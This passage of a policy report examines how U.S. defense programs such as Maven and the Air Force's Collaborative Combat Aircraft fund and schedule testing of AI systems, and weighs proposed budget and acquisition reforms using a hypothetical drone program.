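Maven shows how all these problems can occur in one system. The name covers both the image-recognition program and the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines the program's detections with other data on a map and helps users choose a weapon for each target. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describe most of the steps below. The information on early funding comes from the studies of the software pilot line.

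| Date | What happened | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | DoD started Project Maven | RDT&E money |
| FY2021 | Maven joined the software pilot line | Budget Activity 8, within RDT&E |
| 2022 | DoD split most of the work between CDAO and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) | CDAO paid for Smart System licenses; NGA managed the image-recognition models |
| May 2024 | DoD signed a five-year Smart System contract with Palantir | Up to $480 million |
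| May 2025 | DoD raised the contract's limit | Nearly $1.3 billion through 2029 |
| March 2026 | The Deputy Secretary ordered the Smart System's conversion to a program of record | A line of its own in the budget and the five-year plan |
| FY2027 request | DoD asked for money for the Smart System and the Joint Fires Network, a related platform | $2.3 billion for both |

A program of record is an established program with its own place in the budget. NGA's part of Maven had already become one in 2023, according to a Palantir press release quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

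Other organizations bought access. NGA awarded Palantir a $28 million contract for its own analysts, according to MeriTalk, and the Army Research Laboratory signed a five-year contract worth about $100 million, according to GovConWire. The contract limits don't show how much DoD has spent, and none of the totals lists testing separately.

The new status should make retesting easier to plan, because the program can request money for it five years ahead. In the March memo, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg also promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards". But he told the research and engineering office to adjust the schedule for any part of the transition that would harm delivery to users, so the office could probably postpone a new test requirement that slowed delivery. The transition was due to finish by the end of September, and a former senior defense official told DefenseScoop that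 such a rush had probably left security flaws.

NGA officials told GAO that DoD first funded Maven without well-defined requirements so that it could get new capabilities quickly. The officials later found that they couldn't hold suppliers to their weekly deliveries. They have since been adding performance requirements to follow-on contracts, and they tried out several suppliers' products under small contracts before making larger purchases. GAO also reported that the program's teams include test officials, and that the program had trouble working out which rights to suppliers' data and software it needed, even after a two-day meeting.

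The best-known results measure speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using the Smart System needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000, according to an assessment that CSIS quotes. Cameron Stanley, the head of CDAO, said Maven had helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in the war with Iran, or about 342 a day. Neither figure measures how often the software misidentified an object or how many of those errors analysts caught.

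Since January 2026, Maven has met most of the triggers for a retest. Its users grew from about 50,000 to more than 100,000 by September, Mazol said. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). The software now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026). A logistics planner needs different things from it than a targeting officer does, so a good test result in one job is little evidence of how well it will work in the other.

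Maven also faced a change of model for reasons unrelated to performance. Anthropic's Claude had powered its language functions. After Anthropic refused to drop limits on Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, DoD labeled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered its products removed. A federal judge ruled against the designation in August. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that DoD was still preparing in September to move all classified AI work to other models by October.

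Replacing a language model is a larger change than an ordinary update, because the new model may answer the same question differently. Testers need to record the old model's answers before they lose access to it. No program could have budgeted for this retest two years earlier, which is a good reason to keep a reserve.

### Learning from use

Supporters of faster fielding argue that real use reveals more than long tests beforehand. In the January strategy, Hegseth called for putting AI in operators' hands and gathering feedback "within days not years". Testers can't foresee every situation, and by the time a slow test ends, the version tested may no longer be in use. During the test, units have to manage with an older model or none.

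Maven's history partly supports this view. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told DefenseScoop that Maven succeeded because it had very little structure, and that it probably wouldn't have grown as fast if DoD had made it a program of record earlier. Stanley said operational users rework their procedures around the software and improve them. A test team working alone probably wouldn't find all those improvements.

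Still, growth shows that people find a system useful, and they can find it useful without knowing how often it is wrong. Users also notice false alarms much more easily than missed targets. If the hypothetical drone marks a rock as a truck, an analyst can see the mistake and report it. But if it misses 40 of 100 trucks, the analyst sees 60 correct alerts and may conclude that the model works well.

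Putting office tools into use quickly is therefore a good way to learn about them, because people can see most mistakes and correct them easily. For target recognition, this approach works better after a basic test and with a limited release. The program could first run the new version beside the old one without showing its alerts to commanders, then have analysts examine the cases where their results differ.

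It would also have to pay someone to look for trucks that both versions missed. Suppose the drones record 1,000 hours of footage without alerts each month, and analysts watch a random 2 percent of it. At $100 an hour, those 20 hours a month would cost $24,000 a year, just over 1 percent of the $2 million retesting budget. Where trucks are rare, the analysts would need to watch more of the footage.

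## Judging whether testing kept pace

Public records may show whether testers examined each version of a military AI system before units began using it, and whether the program had the money to test on time. These records come from several offices, and some are no longer public. Outsiders usually can't see how well the system did in its tests.

### A procedure for checking a program

1. Find the program's money. DoD's R-1 exhibit lists research lines and its P-1 exhibit lists procurement. The services' justification books give more detail, usually including a heading for test costs. For each year, note what DoD requested, what Congress provided and what the program spent.
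2. Look for the test strategy. Programs rarely publish one, but DOT&E's annual report gives the titles of those it approved.
3. Check whether the program is on the oversight list, and note the list's date.
4. Collect the test reports, and note which version each one covers.
5. Find out when units received each version for real use. A contract award or a demonstration doesn't count as fielding.
6. Read later audits by GAO and the Inspector General. Some are entirely secret. The DoD Office of Inspector General lists a December 2025 audit of how cyber protection teams report their readiness, but has no redacted version to offer.

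The next step is to compare the dates, version by version. The table does this for one year of the hypothetical drone program, with invented dates. Each version stays in use for three months.

| Version | Reached units | Testers finished | Months in use before a test was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 1 | December 1, a month earlier | 0 |
| 2 | April 1 | May 1 | 1 |
| 3 | July 1 | Never | 3 |
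| 4 | October 1 | November 1 | 1 |

The program could truthfully report testing three of its four versions, but only one of those tests finished before fielding. Units spent five months of the year using a version that testers hadn't finished examining. Comparing the size of each test with the size of the change also helps show whether testing kept pace.

### DOT&E's share of research funding

A budget ratio is much quicker to produce than a version table, because the Department of War's R-1 exhibit lists both DOT&E's account and total RDT&E funding.

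| | FY2025 actual | FY2026 | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOT&E, $ million | 348.7 | 336.1 | 112.4 |
| All RDT&E money, $ billion | 143.3 | 210.4 | 343.7 |
| DOT&E's share | 0.24% | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| RDT&E money without mandatory funding, $ billion | 143.3 | 144.9 | 218.8 |
| DOT&E's share without mandatory funding | 0.24% | 0.23% | 0.05% |

DOT&E's budget would fall by 68 percent in two years, but its share of total RDT&E funding would fall by 87 percent because the total would grow to 2.4 times its FY2025 level. This distortion is clearest in FY2026, when DOT&E's budget fell by less than 4 percent but its share fell by a third after the 2025 reconciliation law added $65.5 billion to the total. The FY2027 total includes $124.9 billion in mandatory funding that Congress may not approve.

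Even without mandatory funding, the ratio only roughly compares spending on independent oversight with spending on research and development, some of which will never lead to a system that needs an operational test. It doesn't measure how much DoD tests, because programs and services pay for most tests. If the hypothetical drone program doubled its test budget to $16 million, DOT&E's share wouldn't rise. The ratio doesn't measure AI testing either, because DOT&E oversees ships, missiles and body armor from the same account.

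### Following the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft

The Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) program is a useful test of the procedure because it depends on AI and has been widely publicized. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), the Air Force wants these jet-powered drones to fly alongside crewed fighters, using AI-driven software that can work with human pilots and take direction from them.

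Most of the dates below come from U.S. Air Force announcements. The date of the first flight is from the Congressional Research Service (2025). Scramble's *USAF's unmanned Collaborative Combat Aircraft gain momentum* describes the software tests, and Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme as USAF makes nearly $1 billion* describes the April exercise.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
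| April 2024 | The Air Force chooses General Atomics and Anduril to build test aircraft |
| May 1, 2025 | The Air Force announces that ground testing has begun |
| August 27, 2025 | General Atomics' prototype flies for the first time |
| September 30, 2025 | CCA is on DOT&E's oversight list |
| February 2026 | The Air Force announces tests of a shared software architecture, then flights with inert weapons |
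| April 2026 | An experimental Air Force unit finishes an exercise with the aircraft |
| June 17, 2026 | Both companies receive production contracts |
| July 15, 2026 | The Air Force announces that Anduril's aircraft has fired a missile at a digital target |
| August 13, 2026 | The Air Force announces that it has evaluated prototype portable control stations |

The Air Force ordered the aircraft before choosing the main supplier of the software to fly them. The contracts cover at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace were still competing for the software role, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026).

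This doesn't prove that testing had fallen behind. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon* explains that the Air Force intends both aircraft to work with different suppliers' software, so it can start building them while the software competition continues. Shephard Media's *June drone digest* (2026) reports that Anduril's first production aircraft will support more testing before operational use. The tests should be compared with the date a unit receives the aircraft for real missions, and no announcement of this has been found so far.

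The open competition gives testers more work. Two aircraft and three software products make six combinations, if every product can run on both aircraft, and a good result for one is only weak evidence about the others. Choosing a single software supplier would reduce the combinations to two, but each later update might need testing on both aircraft.

### Where the public trail stops

The public record has enough dates to follow the aircraft but not the software. No announcement found so far links a software version to a specific test, so an outsider can't fill in even the first row of a version table. A General Atomics prototype crashed shortly after takeoff and resumed flying about a month later, after safety and software upgrades, according to a Breaking Defense report quoted by AIAA, a professional society for aerospace engineers. So the software changed during testing, but AIAA's summary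 doesn't show which earlier tests the company repeated.

According to ExecutiveGov, the companies lead developmental tests, Edwards Air Force Base in California provides independent assessments, and the experimental unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada evaluates operations. The Air Force therefore gets some evidence from outside the companies, but a unit's exercise isn't necessarily a formal operational test under a plan approved by DOT&E.

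*Air Force Fires AIM-120 From YFQ-44A in Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program Milestone* (Bennet, 2026) reports that an Air Force test wing led the missile test. The U.S. Air Force called it a "live-fire test" because the aircraft fired a weapon, but the live-fire testing that DOT&E oversees examines survivability and damage. A shot at a digital target can't show physical damage, so this event alone doesn't show that the program has met that requirement.

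DOT&E's annual report for FY2025 includes CCA on the oversight list but has no article about it, and lists no evaluation of the program and no test strategy or plan approved under its name that year. These omissions may have an ordinary explanation. DOT&E published only 28 system evaluations in FY2025, while its oversight list had 173 programs. It also approved three classified plans without naming the programs, and it could have approved a CCA strategy in another year. But the report lists an approved strategy for an Army prototype of an autonomous transport vehicle, so such approvals aren't always secret.

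An outsider would also struggle to confirm that CCA is still on the list. An earlier copy of DOT&E's *Publications* page had a public list dated May 14, 2026. The page for DOT&E's *T&E Oversight List* (2026) now links only to a July version that requires a DoD access card.

In January 2025, the Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might consider whether the Air Force had adequately planned for testing and using large numbers of Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). No public audit found so far addresses that question. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 of DoD's costliest programs but doesn't include an individual assessment of CCA.

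### Telling a lack of money from other causes

If a version table shows a late or missing test, four questions help establish whether the budget was the cause.

| Question | Where to look | What a "no" suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Did DoD request the test money? | Justification books and the test strategy | The program didn't plan for the test, or someone cut it before the request |
| Did Congress provide it? | Appropriations acts and their funding tables | Congress cut or rejected the request |
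| Did it arrive on time and stay with the program? | Dates of the acts, and DoD's spending and reprogramming reports | A late budget or mid-year cut may have delayed the test |
| Was it the right kind of money? | The account, compared with the type of test | The program had money that it couldn't legally use |

Some records for the third question are public. The Department of War's *Operation and Maintenance Budget Execution Quarter Report* (2026) lists what DoD requested for each budget line, what Congress enacted, what DoD moved and what it had committed by March 31. For Army maneuver units, Congress provided $4.40 billion of the $4.67 billion requested. But a small test could easily be missed in a line this large, since the hypothetical drone's $2 million of annual retesting would be less than 0.05 percent of it.

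A "no" to one of the questions doesn't prove that money caused the delay. The analyst also needs to ask whether the test would have finished in time if the right money had been available from the start. Suppose the hypothetical drone program fields an update on April 1 and its retest takes a month. The money arrives in February because of a late budget, but the testers don't receive labeled pictures of snow until April 15. The money came early enough for the retest to finish by April 1, so the late pictures caused the delay. That conclusion would change if the program had needed the same money to collect the pictures.

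If the answer to all four questions is yes, the cause lies elsewhere. Vacant posts, or test plans waiting for a reviewer, would point to a staff shortage. Most programs in GAO's 2026 assessment reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most said they hadn't replaced staff who left. If testers had money and people but couldn't get the supplier's training data, the problem may be in the contract. A program with no measurable requirement for accuracy may have run tests without a passing standard. A dated order that moved up fielding or waived a test would show that leaders chose to field the system sooner or skip the test.

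Testing can fall short for several reasons at once, as DOT&E's FY2025 results suggest. The office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four. The reasons for the shortfalls included a lack of operational testing before early fielding, differences between the tested and fielded systems, poor simulations and limits at the test ranges. DOT&E didn't say how many cases each reason explained, or why programs had fielded systems before operational testing.

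DOT&E rejected one test strategy and one test plan because there weren't enough resources to check that their simulations were accurate. The FY2025 adequacy results were similar to those of the previous nine years, but the office didn't lose staff until May, when most of the fiscal year had passed.

### Did money hold back the uncrewed aircraft?

DoD requested $557.1 million for CCA as a whole in FY2025 and planned at the time to spend $1.65 billion in FY2027, all of it RDT&E money. Its actual FY2027 request was $2.58 billion, but the Congressional Research Service includes procurement in that figure, so the two FY2027 amounts aren't directly comparable. Neither includes a separate amount for testing. An outsider would have to go through the Air Force's justification books to find one.

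Congress hasn't finished the FY2027 bills, but the committees that have acted support most of the request. The Senate Armed Services Committee backed the full $2.58 billion, the House Appropriations Committee proposed $2.54 billion, and the House Armed Services Committee proposed $2.44 billion, about 95 percent of the request.

The timing is harder to interpret. Congress passed the full FY2026 appropriation on February 3, 2026. Twenty days later, the Air Force announced a new phase of developmental testing (*Collaborative Combat Aircraft program progresses through deliberate weapons integration testing*, U.S. Air Force, 2026). The program might have been waiting for the money, or it might just have finished the previous phase. The planned start date would help settle this.

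The late budget evidently didn't delay production, since the contracts came four months ahead of schedule, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. There is also no sign that the program has the wrong kind of money. It has RDT&E money for development and has requested procurement money for the aircraft. Choosing between accounts will be harder when the Air Force updates software that units already use.

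The public evidence is clearer about leadership choices. The Air Force decided to start production while companies were still competing to supply the main software, and no public record suggests that a shortage of test money forced it to. Staffing may have affected oversight, since DOT&E's air group had fewer than half its former positions in January 2026, but no record connects those losses to the lack of a published CCA evaluation.

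There is no public evidence that a lack of money has held back CCA testing, and too little to conclude that the testing has been adequate. It is too early to say whether testing has kept pace with fielding, because the Air Force hasn't announced that units have the aircraft for real missions.

### The missing records

Most of the uncertainty about CCA comes from five kinds of records that outsiders don't have.

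| Missing record | What outsiders can't conclude without it |
|---|---|
| The approved test strategy, if there is one | Whether the program skipped a test that it had agreed to run |
| Planned and actual test spending for each year | Whether the program cut its test budget or spent the money on something else |
| Software versions, with test and release dates | Whether testers examined the version that units receive |
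| Test results and the conditions in which testers obtained them | Whether the software works well enough for its missions |
| The reasons for delays or changes to the test schedule | Whether money, staff, data, requirements or a leader's decision caused them |

DoD has good reason to keep some test results secret. An opponent who knew the conditions in which the software failed to recognize an aircraft could try to create them. A list of version numbers and test dates would reveal much less, although it could still show which versions had received little testing.

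Congress and GAO can see more than the public can. A congressional committee could ask the Air Force for the missing dates and test spending figures without publishing them. A member of the public can file a Freedom of Information Act request, but the response may come too late to affect the fielding of a fast-changing AI model.

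## Choosing among budget reforms

The proposed budget reforms address different obstacles. Some would bring money sooner or ease the rules on categories, some would make money easier to move during the year, and a few would strengthen the offices that oversee tests. The reforms can be compared by how they would affect the hypothetical drone program's two problems. The program must wait 21 months for the $8 million it needs for initial testing, and if its supplier moves to monthly updates, it will be $4 million a year short for full retests.

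### What the PPBE commission proposed

The Commission on PPBE Reform made 28 recommendations in 2024. The first was to replace PPBE with a new "Defense Resourcing System". The commission also wanted to organize the budget by capability, so that Congress could see the research, procurement and operating costs of surveillance aircraft, for example, together. Another proposal would merge some of RDT&E's budget activities, the numbered stages that run from basic research to upgrades of systems already in use.

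To make the spending categories less restrictive, the commission proposed letting programs use RDT&E, procurement or operations money for the whole life of their software. This would go further than the software pilot line, which only selected programs can use.

Three other proposals address money that arrives late or is in the wrong budget line. They would let DoD carry 5 percent of its yearly operations and personnel money into the next fiscal year, move larger sums between budget lines without asking Congress first, and start some new work under a continuing resolution.

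A 5 percent carryover would let DoD keep $14.7 billion of the operations money Congress enacted for FY2026, but the amount for a single program would be small. If every program kept the same percentage, the hypothetical drone program could carry over $100,000 of its $2 million retesting budget, a fifth of the cost of one full retest. That might pay for a small test that slipped from September to October. A service could let the program keep more, but that would leave less for fuel and repairs.

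Higher reprogramming thresholds might not help a small program. If Congress raised the FY2020 rule's dollar limit from $10 million to $25 million but kept the 20 percent limit, a service could still add only $6 million without prior approval, and the drone program needs $8 million.

### What DoD adopted

The Department of Defense published its reform plan on January 16, 2025, four days before the change of administration. The department endorsed 26 of the commission's 35 distinct proposals (some of the 28 recommendations had several parts) and aimed to carry out most of them by the end of 2028. It said the other nine wouldn't improve military capability enough to justify the effort and cost.

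The plan includes the carryover, the higher thresholds, relief under continuing resolutions and a review to merge budget lines. It does not include a budget organized by capability or a reduction in the number of RDT&E budget activities. On categories, it proposes matching the funding of a program and its office to the program's main activity, but it does not propose letting any account pay for software.

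DoD can make some of these changes itself, but Congress has to agree to the ones that would help most during the year. The department had already asked for operations carryover and higher thresholds with its FY2025 budget, but the committees left its wording out of their bills. DoD pointed out that Congress allows similar flexibility elsewhere. For example, the Defense Health Program can carry over operations money, and the Department of Homeland Security can keep half of the uncommitted money in some annual accounts.

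Little has changed since. DoD spent all of FY2025 under continuing resolutions, and the FY2027 stopgap still bars new programs from starting. The President sent Congress the FY2027 request on April 3, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). That was two months after the legal deadline, and none of the flexibility proposals would prevent such a delay.

### Faster acquisition

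Congress moved faster on reforming acquisition, which covers how programs are managed and contracts are awarded. Two bills shaped the debate in 2025. Senator Roger Wicker's FoRGED Act (Fostering Reform and Government Efficiency in Defense) would repeal many older acquisition laws and make it easier to buy commercial products. The SPEED Act (Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery), from Representatives Mike Rogers and Adam Smith, focused on how DoD sets requirements.

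The SPEED Act, as introduced and posted on Congress.wiki, would also change the mission of DoD's acquisition chief from delivering "timely, cost-effective capabilities" to "expeditiously providing" what the armed forces need, as cost-effectively as practicable. The bill would amend the law on DOT&E's duties as well.

The FY2026 defense authorization act, which became law in December 2025, adopted parts of this agenda. It gave a legal basis to portfolio acquisition executives, who manage groups of related programs, and directed DoD to reform its commercial buying. It also required an alternative test pathway for designated programs. The act left the annual budget calendar in place, so a program that moves through acquisition faster can still wait as long as before for its test funding.

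Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an overhaul of DoD's own rules in November 2025. Portfolio acquisition executives were to replace the program executive officers who had supervised groups of programs, and would have more freedom to trade cost and performance for speed. Hegseth also wanted them to shift money from struggling programs to more promising ones, but they still have to follow Congress's limits on reprogramming because the Secretary can't waive appropriations law.

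A portfolio executive could be the drone team's best chance of getting money early. If a related program is running late and can't spend $8 million this year, the executive could propose moving that money to the drone's tests. The team might then wait a few months instead of 21, though the other program would need its money back later. The executive could also choose to buy more drones with the money instead of testing them.

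Hegseth's stated aim of accepting more acquisition risk to reduce operational risk is relevant to that choice. Acquisition risk includes the chance that a program wastes money or fails. Operational risk is the danger to troops who lack a useful weapon or have one that doesn't work. This trade is sensible when DoD pays for three competing prototypes and expects two to fail. It is a weaker argument for skipping a test, because a fault the test would have caught stays in the model and becomes an operational risk when a unit starts using it.

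### The FY2027 bills

The House passed its FY2027 authorization bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, 2026, according to POGO. The Senate voted 50 to 46 on taking up its own version, which wasn't enough to bring the bill to the floor. In September, POGO thought negotiators might have to work from the Senate committee's text. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page still listed no compromise text in December.

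*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compares the two bills and finds their reforms more modest than the previous year's. The table covers the proposals most relevant to testing AI.

| Proposal | Bill | Possible effect on testing |
|---|---|---|
| Let portfolio executives move up to 10 percent of their RDT&E money to procurement | House | Successful prototypes reach production sooner, but less money may remain for tests |
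| Let several appropriations pay for software throughout its life | House | Programs have fewer problems with categories |
| Create acquisition standards and accounts for autonomous systems | House | Depends on whether the standards and accounts cover testing |
| List public and private test sites, and allow regional test hubs | House | Small programs can find somewhere to test more easily |
| Limit the alternative test pathway to software programs | Senate | Depends on what the pathway requires |
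| Put DoD's review of autonomous weapons and AI into law | Senate | Validation and testing become legal requirements |

Under the 10 percent rule, a portfolio with $300 million of RDT&E money could move $30 million to procurement, as much as the hypothetical drone program's entire FY2029 budget. That would help a program that had finished testing and was waiting for money to buy the product. But RDT&E also pays for most initial tests, so an executive could fund production of one system by postponing tests of another. Field's summary mentions no requirement to finish or protect testing first.

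The House proposal on software is closer to what the drone program needs. It directs the Secretary to revise budget guidance so that programs can use various appropriations throughout a software system's life. A program with $2 million of operations money could then spend it on any of its retests, but the proposal wouldn't provide the extra $4 million for monthly updates.

The test-site list would cover state, federal, university, nonprofit and company facilities, according to the House Armed Services Committee. It wouldn't include test data, so the drone team couldn't get labeled pictures from it.

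The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) would make a narrow change to the test pathway. It would apply the test pathway to programs under the software acquisition pathway, replacing a reference to "software and covered hardware". The drone's model might qualify if DoD managed it as a software program. The amendment doesn't fund testing or define how much is enough.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's proposal on AI reviews would do more to create a duty to test. The committee says the bill would put the review process into law, with standards for human judgment, requirements for validation and testing, prohibited uses and a central record of incidents. Much of DoD's AI test policy is now in manuals that its leaders can change or waive. A legal duty would be harder to set aside, though its value would depend on whether it applied to every significant update or only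 to the first version.

### Measures aimed at testing itself

GAO raised three questions for Congress in its June 2026 audit of DOT&E, without recommending an answer to any of them:

- Does the law need to require DOT&E to oversee middle-tier and other programs outside the major-program rules, including classified ones?
- Does the director have enough authority over staffing and the type of leadership posts to provide the oversight Congress expects?
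- Does DoD need action to develop its own store of digital test data, and does DOT&E need more secure workspace for classified programs?

Explicitly requiring DOT&E to oversee middle-tier efforts would close a gap, since the office covered only 15 of about 110 in February 2026. Without more staff, though, it could have too many programs to oversee well. Adding the other 95 efforts to the 173 programs on its FY2025 list would make 268, or about six for each of the 45 civilian positions it had in January 2026. That is twice the ratio before the 2025 cuts. Congress could reduce the load by requiring full oversight only for certain systems, such as those that help choose targets, and a short review for the rest.

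The second question matters because the Secretary currently decides the office's size. Authority to restore the senior deputy posts would help only if the budget funded them. A legal minimum staff size would protect the office better, but it could preserve posts after the work had changed.

Reviewers lost access to test records after the 2025 cuts, and a government-owned data store would keep that from happening again. For the hypothetical drone, testers could compare the twelfth version with the first even if both the supplier and the test contractor had changed. They could also reuse pictures that no developer had used for training. The store would need its own budget, as well as strict rules to keep suppliers from seeing those pictures.

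None of these measures guarantees money for a program's tests. The commission's list, DoD's plan and Field's comparison of the FY2027 bills contain no proposal to reserve a fixed share of program budgets for testing. Such a rule would at least stop a manager from using the test budget to cover a development overrun.

The share would be hard to set, however. Initial testing takes $8 million of the hypothetical program's $30 million in FY2029, or 27 percent. If the budget fell to $12 million after the main development ended, the same share would provide $3.2 million. That is more than the $2 million needed for quarterly retests but only about half of the $6 million needed for full monthly ones. If the program automated most of its monthly tests and they cost $1.6 million a year, the share would provide twice what it needed.

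Budgeting a separate amount for each planned update would work better. The program could request $2 million for four full retests and show Congress how the sum would change with more updates or cheaper methods. The manager could move unused test money to other work after testers from outside the program confirmed that testing was finished. Otherwise, a manager could declare the testing finished too early.

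Congress could also withhold other money until a test is complete. The Senate bill would do something similar for the Navy's Integrated Combat Systems, holding back 25 percent of their FY2027 money until the Navy installs and demonstrates a prototype data system aboard a destroyer, including AI software and a pipeline for testing new code. For the drone, Congress could withhold a quarter of the $22 million development budget, or $5.5 million, until operational testers report. The $8 million for tests would have to stay available, since the program couldn't meet the condition without it.

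### Which reforms would help the drone program

The table assumes that each reform takes effect alone. All the drone program's costs are invented.

| Reform | Main obstacle it addresses | The 21-month wait for $8 million | The extra $4 million a year for monthly updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget by capability, or merged budget lines | Mid-year flexibility | Shorter, if other work gives up money | Possible, at the expense of other work |
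| Any account can pay for software | Categories | No change | No new money, but fewer tests stall over categories |
| 5 percent carryover | Timing at the year's end | No change | About $100,000 |
| Higher reprogramming thresholds | Mid-year flexibility | Little help while the 20 percent limit applies | Little change |
| New starts under a continuing resolution | Timing of late budgets | Prevents extra months of waiting | No change |
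| Portfolio executives | Mid-year flexibility | Shorter, if the executive favors the tests | Possible, if the executive favors the tests |
| 10 percent shift to procurement | Categories | No change | No help, and may reduce test money |
| Wider DOT&E mandate | Test oversight | No change, or a further review | No change |
| Government test data store | Test capacity | No change | Could lower the cost of each retest |
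| Protected test money | Competition within the program | Protects the money after it arrives | Pays for the updates if the amount rises with their number |

None of these reforms would speed up the ordinary route, in which the drone's $8 million arrives in October 2028. The ones that could get money to the team sooner take it from somewhere else. This works for an occasional surprise but not for monthly retesting, for which the program would need another $4 million every year. Under the FY2020 rule, a service could add that much to a $30 million line, but only $2.4 million if the line fell to $12 million. The program would still have to put the cost of regular retesting into the five-year plan.

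The reforms would work better in combination. A portfolio executive could use flexible money to cover the first months after a supplier changes its schedule, while the program requests a permanent increase. Broader budget categories would let the program spend that money on whichever test came next. A protected test budget would then keep the increase from being spent on development. Even so, better planning could avoid most of the first 21 months of delay without any new law.

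### Why appropriators keep control

Members of Congress have practical reasons to refuse DoD more freedom over its budget. If they let it combine accounts or move larger sums, they may learn only afterward that it spent money on something they had rejected. Annual limits also give the committees a regular chance to demand information. In its plan, DoD promises better budget documents in return for fewer budget lines, but Congress would have to give up detailed control before knowing how well the new documents worked.

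The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* gives recent grounds for distrust. The committee acknowledges that the administration is sending budget details somewhat more promptly, but says DoD requested authority for some multiyear contracts only in a correction issued months after the budget. It would add new reporting requirements. Field also finds that lawmakers worry DoD hasn't used flexible authorities they gave it in recent years, which weakens the case for granting more.

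The committee is especially critical of one-time mandatory funding. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, DoD had committed only 50 percent of the money in it. GAO found that DoD typically commits more than 80 percent of its RDT&E money in the first year. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because DoD has until the end of FY2029 to commit the reconciliation money and so has less reason to hurry. Still, the figure shows that fewer restrictions don't necessarily lead to faster spending.

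Appropriators also argue that needs that recur every year belong in the annual budget. Their FY2027 bill would move nearly $69 billion that the administration had requested as mandatory money into annual funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. Their argument is mostly about munitions, but it also applies to quarterly retesting.

This control takes time, and much of the delay falls on small programs. The committees can reasonably insist on approving a $500 million change to a missile program, but applying similar procedures to an $8 million test takes time out of proportion to the money at stake. Congress could allow small transfers into testing without prior approval, as long as DoD reported them every quarter, and keep the present limits on moving money out of testing. DoD already seeks quarterly reporting for small reprogrammings in its plan, although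 the plan doesn't single out tests.

### Flexible money without a duty to test

Some managers would spend flexible money on whatever their program needs most, including tests, but reformers often assume that programs generally would. A manager who has seen a model fail in snow, for example, may be eager to retest it but unable to find money that can be used for the test.

But the person controlling the money also has deadlines to meet. If the hypothetical program received an unrestricted $4 million, its manager could pay for eight more full retests or hire developers to finish a new function sooner. Users would see the new function, while the retests might only confirm that the model still worked or find a fault that delayed its release. DoD's current measures of success reward speed and use, so the manager would have good reason to choose the function.

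The evidence for this concern is mostly indirect. The reports on the software pilot line didn't measure testing, and the limited oversight of the middle tier doesn't prove that its managers avoided tests.

A testing requirement can also do harm if it is too rigid. Requiring a $0.5 million retest before every monthly release would delay a security fix that needed only a few hours of automated checks. Congress could instead require an independent test only for larger changes, such as retraining the drone's model to find a different target. If an emergency justified fielding such a change before the test, a named official could approve a limited release, set aside money for the postponed test and give a date for finishing it.
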